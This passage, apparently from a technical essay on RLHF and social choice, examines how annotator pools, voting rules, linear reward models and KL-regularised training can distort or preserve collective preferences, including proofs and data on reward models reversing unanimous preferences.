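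The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the simulated colour preferences of 1,000 people. The proportional method's answers beat the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for DPO. But DPO gave at least one colour essentially none of its share, while the proportional method gave every colour at least 9% of its share. On more realistic prompts about writing style, the minimum was 50% for the proportional method and 38% for DPO, and their win rates were almost the same. GPT-4.1 supplied the judgments about style, so the experiment didn't test the method on real people's disagreements.

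"Population" here means the people who made the comparisons. If 70% of them belong to group one, the method gives X 70% of the time, even though only 40% of the public wants it. A developer would still have to recruit a more representative pool or reweight the existing one.

### Whether pooling avoids the objection

The pooled reward model has the same bias. It scores X above Y when fitted to the pool of 70 and 30, and policy training then favours X. A small recruiting error can also have a large effect under either approach. If support for X moves from 49% to 51%, both strong training on a pooled reward model and Nash learning can switch from always giving Y to always giving X. A proportional method would raise the share of X answers by only two percentage points.

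A defender of pooling can reply that it at least involves no claim to represent anyone. The usual method, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* notes, assumes a shared truth, so it needs careful annotators but not representative ones. This avoids falsely presenting the model as democratic, but it also gives the developer no reason to check whether a different pool would have preferred Y.

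A developer can use an explicit voting rule without claiming to represent the public. It can describe a result as the majority view of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers and publish their traits along with the rule. Outsiders could then reweight the votes and see whether the winner changes. They can't do that with Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which doesn't show which annotator made which comparison.

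## Whether the chosen rule survives training

A developer who recruits a representative panel and applies a stated voting rule gets verdicts only on particular responses. To extend those verdicts to new prompts and responses, the developer trains a reward model, then trains the policy on its scores. Either training step can undo the properties the voting rule guaranteed.

Most of the guarantees discussed so far assume that training can set each response's score separately. A real reward model computes every score from the same parameters, so correcting one score changes others.

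### Linear social choice

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, by Luise Ge and colleagues, studies this problem in a simplified setting called *linear social choice*. Each response $y$ has a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(y)$, and the reward model can choose only a weight for each feature:

$$r_\theta(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\,\phi_j(y).$$

Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, using their own weights. The voting rule has to return a single list of weights, which determines the collective ranking.

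Some reward models work this way, because the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final layer, which produces the score. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the rest of the network too, so the linear setting is a special case that is easy to analyse.

Weights can't produce every ranking. Suppose length is the only feature, and in the running example C is longer than A but shorter than B. A positive weight gives the order B, C, A and a negative weight gives A, C, B, so no weight puts C first, although C wins the Borda count.

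A linear reward model can represent more rankings when it has more features. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) prove in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that $d$ features are enough to put $d+1$ responses in any order, unless the responses' features line up in some special way. A reward model can therefore usually reproduce any ranking of three responses to one prompt. But it must use the same weights for every prompt, and a large dataset contains far more responses than the model has features.

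### Reversing a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A. This happens with the Bradley-Terry loss and with any similar convex loss, even if the developer has every annotator's complete ranking.

An example along the lines of their proof has 100 annotators and four responses, scored for directness and accuracy.

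| Response | Directness | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 10 | 8 | 1.48 |
| E | 6 | 0 | 0.61 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| F′ | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

Seventy-five annotators like both accuracy and directness but care twice as much about accuracy, so they rank the responses D, E, F′, F. The other 25 like accuracy but strongly dislike directness, and rank them F′, F, E, D. All 100 prefer F′ to F. The Borda count gives F′ 150 points and F 50, so a reward model that could set each score freely would score F′ well above F.

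The best linear fit adds about 0.10 to the score for each point of directness and about 0.06 for each point of accuracy. F′ has one point less directness than F and one point more accuracy, so it scores lower. The fit also fails to reproduce the majority's full ranking, although other weights could have done so.

The other comparisons cause the reversal. E beats F and F′ by 75 to 25 despite having no accuracy, so the model needs a substantial weight on directness. Even then, it predicts that E wins only about 63% of the time. Weighting accuracy more than directness would put F′ above F, but those two responses differ by only one point on each feature, so the loss on that pair would barely fall. The fit to the larger differences would get worse.

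The proof starts with three responses, at $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, which two groups of annotators rank in opposite orders. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the best fit puts all the weight on the first feature. The proof then adds a near-copy of each response, making six in total. The third response's copy has less of the first feature than the original, but both groups slightly prefer it. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they hardly change the fitted weights, so the model ranks the third response's copy below the original. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof contains an incorrect value, but that the theorem still holds after correcting it.

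*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, compares the cause to a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between the two responses' scores produces a high loss in either direction, so disagreement limits the size of the weights. Training allocates this budget to the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which tend to be common ones or ones between very different responses.

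A limit on the weights can have the same effect with only one annotator. Suppose the responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0.1)$, and the annotator weights the features by 0.5 and 1, and so ranks the responses $a$, $c$, $b$. If the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. It scores $b$ at 0 and $c$ at about −0.09, which reverses the annotator's preference between them.

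### A rule that keeps unanimity

Training on majority labels would solve the problem in the example, because a linear model can produce the majority's ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that this method follows the majority's ranking whenever such a ranking exists and the features allow it. When the features don't allow it, the model has to reverse some majority, and it can break unanimity because the labels don't distinguish a majority of 51% from one of 100%. Every rule that uses only the direction of each majority has the same problem.

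Their alternative, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, builds the ranking from the top. It considers only the responses that some set of weights could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the most majority wins. It then fills second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continues down the list. In the example, this gives D, E, F′, F.

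The rule always respects unanimous preferences, and it follows the majority's ranking when one exists and the features allow it. A response that most annotators rank first comes first. If an annotator moves the winning response higher, it stays in first place.

These guarantees depend on the assumption that every annotator's ranking is one that some set of weights could produce. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that a developer can't check this without collecting complete rankings. If the assumption is false, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing.

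The rule is also slow. It may have to solve a linear program, which is an optimization problem with linear constraints, for every remaining response each time it fills a place in the ranking. Ranking four responses takes at most 10 of these tests, but ranking 2,000 could take about two million. Ge and colleagues present the work as theory and don't claim that the rule outperforms existing training methods. They show that familiar rules can lose their guarantees in this setting. For example, choosing the ranking that matches the most individual judgments normally respects unanimity, but it can fail to do so when the choice is limited to rankings that a linear model can produce.

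### Larger reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward model more flexible doesn't entirely remove the problem. They replace the weighted sum with a polynomial of any fixed degree and find that unanimity can still fail with only three annotators. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the network's parameters stay within certain limits.

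The counterexamples grow with the model. The one for a polynomial of degree 10 needs 112 responses, and the one for a network 10 units wide needs 1,683, all in carefully chosen positions. A bigger model can therefore fit any one of these datasets, but a larger dataset can provide a counterexample for that model too. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Even if they are right, the result would prove only that such datasets exist, so developers still need to measure how often real data cause reversals.

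Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters even though a large group of annotators will hardly ever agree completely, because the "voters" can be principles instead of people. If a developer trains on judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response can easily beat another on all three. By the theorem, the reward model may still score the worse response higher. Halpern and colleagues add that a method that ignores unanimous agreement ignores the strongest possible evidence of consensus, and that every standard voting rule respects such agreement in the usual setting.

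### How often reversals happen

Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals in data that Google DeepMind collected for its Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 votes, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The researchers sampled 500 votes, containing 2,000 statements, and used a language model to turn each statement into 768 features.

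They compared an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model with a new method. The new method starts by giving each response its own adjustment, $\varepsilon_y$:

$$r(y) = \sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(y) + \varepsilon_y.$$

The method uses the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores match every unanimous and majority preference by a small margin. Where majorities form a cycle, it drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous preference. The adjusted scores are guaranteed to respect unanimity and put a Condorcet winner first.

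However, a response that wasn't in the data has no adjustment, so a developer can score it only with the weights. The full method therefore also penalizes the weights for each preference they get wrong without the adjustments. This reduces reversals but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

The researchers counted the reversals that the weights alone produced, first with all 768 features and then after compressing them into fewer.

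| Features | Unanimous preferences reversed: Bradley-Terry | New method | Other majorities reversed: Bradley-Terry | New method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |

With all features, the Bradley-Terry model reversed 17.5% of all preferences and the new method reversed 1.4%. These percentages are consistent only if about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous. Since 500 votes on four statements give at most 3,000 pairs, the Bradley-Terry model reversed roughly 17 unanimous preferences. Such reversals therefore occur in real data, but they were uncommon.

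The new method did worse on unanimous preferences in all three compressed versions, probably because it weights 3–2 and 5–0 majorities equally, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss gives unanimous pairs more weight. A developer who cares most about unanimous preferences might do better with the Bradley-Terry loss when features are scarce.

The figures for other majorities probably exaggerate the failure of the ordinary model. A Bradley-Terry model is trained to match the share of people on each side, so training penalizes it only slightly for reversing a 3–2 split. With only five voters, such a split is also weak evidence of what most people want. Even a 5–0 result doesn't prove general agreement, because if 80% of the public prefers one statement, five people drawn at random will all prefer it about a third of the time.

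Nasipuri and colleagues also counted reversals among the same preferences they used for fitting, so the results don't show how either method would rank new statements. They ran the Bradley-Terry fit for at most 100 steps, which may have been too few to reach the best fit. They also used a fixed set of features, so a reward model that learns its own features could have quite a different error rate.

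### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy look for a fix that changes the data but keeps the usual loss. A linear model's prediction for a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. The direction of this difference determines who prefers which response, and its length affects how much the pair matters in training. In the example, the difference between D and F′ is about nine times as long as the one between F′ and F.

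They prove that training respects unanimity if every difference has the same length, the comparisons cover all directions evenly, and at least two annotators have different priorities. The guarantee also covers pairs that nobody compared. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. In the example, rescaling alone gives accuracy a larger weight than directness and puts F′ above F.

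Covering all directions evenly is much harder. A language model's responses to a prompt tend to resemble one another, so they will vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest measuring this imbalance, then giving more weight to comparisons in neglected directions or collecting more of them. They haven't yet worked out how many comparisons a developer would need, and the number could be very large with hundreds of features.

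Even perfectly balanced data don't make the model follow the majority's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. If 51% of annotators share one set of priorities and 49% share another, following the majority means adopting the first set completely, then switching to the second if two in a hundred annotators change sides. A compromise between the two may be better. Developers who chose ranked pairs because it respects majorities would presumably disagree, and for them balancing the data isn't enough.

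### The base model's influence

Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with all the right properties can still lead to a policy without them. One reason is the penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model. Under this penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, so it depends on the base model's probabilities as well as the annotators' judgments. Even when the reward scores match the Borda count exactly, training raises the Borda winner's probability by the largest factor but may not make it the policy's most common response.

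Suppose the base model answers the prompt in the running example with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The pooled reward model scores A at −0.17, B at 0.06 and C at 0.12.

| Strength of training, $\beta$ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| 10 | 11% | 56% | 33% |
| 50 | less than 1% | 14% | 86% |

A, B and C each become the most common response at some strength of training, even though the annotators, voting rule and scores stay the same. C overtakes B only when $\beta$ is above about 19.

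Explicit rules have this problem too. If the developer announces the ranked pairs order B, C, A, someone has to turn that order into scores. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, the policy gives B 72% of the time, A 19% and C 9%, so A, which the rule ranked last, appears about twice as often as C, which it ranked second. To let outsiders check how a vote affects the chatbot, the developer would have to publish the rule, the scores, the value of $\beta$ and the base model's response probabilities.

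Developers have good reasons for the penalty. Munos and colleagues mention that a preference model may be more accurate on responses like those it learned from, and that the developer may want to stay close to a policy known to be safe. In Nash learning, they apply the penalty to both players:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

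Each policy loses value by drifting from the base model and gains when its opponent drifts. A larger $\tau$ keeps both closer to the base model.

The penalty also changes the maximal lottery. In the running example, if the base model produces A, B and C equally often and $\tau = 0.05$, their shares change from 27%, 64% and 9% to about 17%, 51% and 32%.

This can prevent the sudden switch from Y to X when support for X rises from 49% to 51%. With the same $\tau$ and a base model that gives X and Y equally often, X's share rises only from 45% to 55%. Ordinary RLHF with a penalty changes just as gradually when there are only two responses, so this case gives no reason to prefer Nash learning.

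*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) compares the two approaches more generally. It proves that the penalty improves the formal properties of the rule behind Nash learning, but that the Borda count still fails key requirements with a penalty. The paper presents this as a principled reason to use Nash learning instead of standard RLHF. This should persuade a developer who accepts those requirements, but someone who prefers Borda because it takes account of the options ranked between the two being compared has already rejected some of the usual requirements.

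### Small errors under strong training

Increasing $\beta$ reduces the base model's influence but also magnifies the effect of reward model errors. Suppose shared parameters raise B's score by 0.1 in the last example. With $\beta = 1$, B's share rises only from 34% to 36%. With $\beta = 50$, it rises from 14% to 96%, and C's share falls to almost nothing. The developer's chosen rule has the most influence when $\beta$ is large enough to outweigh the base model's tendencies but small enough that minor scoring errors don't decide the outcome.

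The reversed preference between F and F′ comes from a score gap of less than 0.05. If the base model produces them equally often, training makes F about 5% more common than F′ with $\beta = 1$, and about ten times as common with $\beta = 50$. The reversal would do little harm here, because D scores so much higher that strong training would make both F and F′ very rare. A reversal between the two best responses would be much more serious. The percentages that Nasipuri and colleagues report count every reversed pair equally, so they don't measure how many reversals would affect what users see.

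The formula for the ideal policy also assumes that training can set the probability of every response to every prompt separately. But the policy, like the reward model, is a neural network with shared parameters, so it can depart from the ideal just as a reward model departs from the Borda count.

### Comparing rules in trained models

Only experiments can show how much of a rule's effect survives all of this. The comparisons of aggregation rules described earlier, including those in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, used small models and simulated people. They show that changing the rule can change a trained model's behaviour when the researchers know everyone's preferences, but not how large the difference would be for a commercial chatbot trained on real disagreements.

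To test that, researchers would start with one base model and one set of human judgments in which several identified annotators rank the responses to each prompt. They would train several policies under each rule, since two training runs under the same rule can also differ. Every policy would also need to drift equally far from the base model. Rules produce scores on different scales, so using the same $\beta$ for all of them could make a difference in training strength look like a difference between rules. Meta's Community Alignment dataset could supply the judgments for a modest version of this test.

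The researchers would then need a measure of success. If they only counted which policy wins more comparisons on average, they would be judging every rule by a standard close to Borda's. To test whether a rule survived training, they could give each policy new prompts, ask a fresh panel to rank a set of candidate responses, and apply the rule to those rankings. A policy trained under ranked pairs should usually favour the response that ranked pairs selects. To learn whether people are better off under that rule, the researchers would also need to know how much the responses matter to them.

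The test would also need to focus on divided prompts. Suppose two rules pick different responses on 10% of prompts, and people prefer one rule's choice 55% of the time on those prompts. Averaged over all prompts, that rule's policy would win only 50.5% of comparisons. Researchers would need about 78,000 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they first identified the prompts where the rules disagree and tested only those, about 800 comparisons would be enough.
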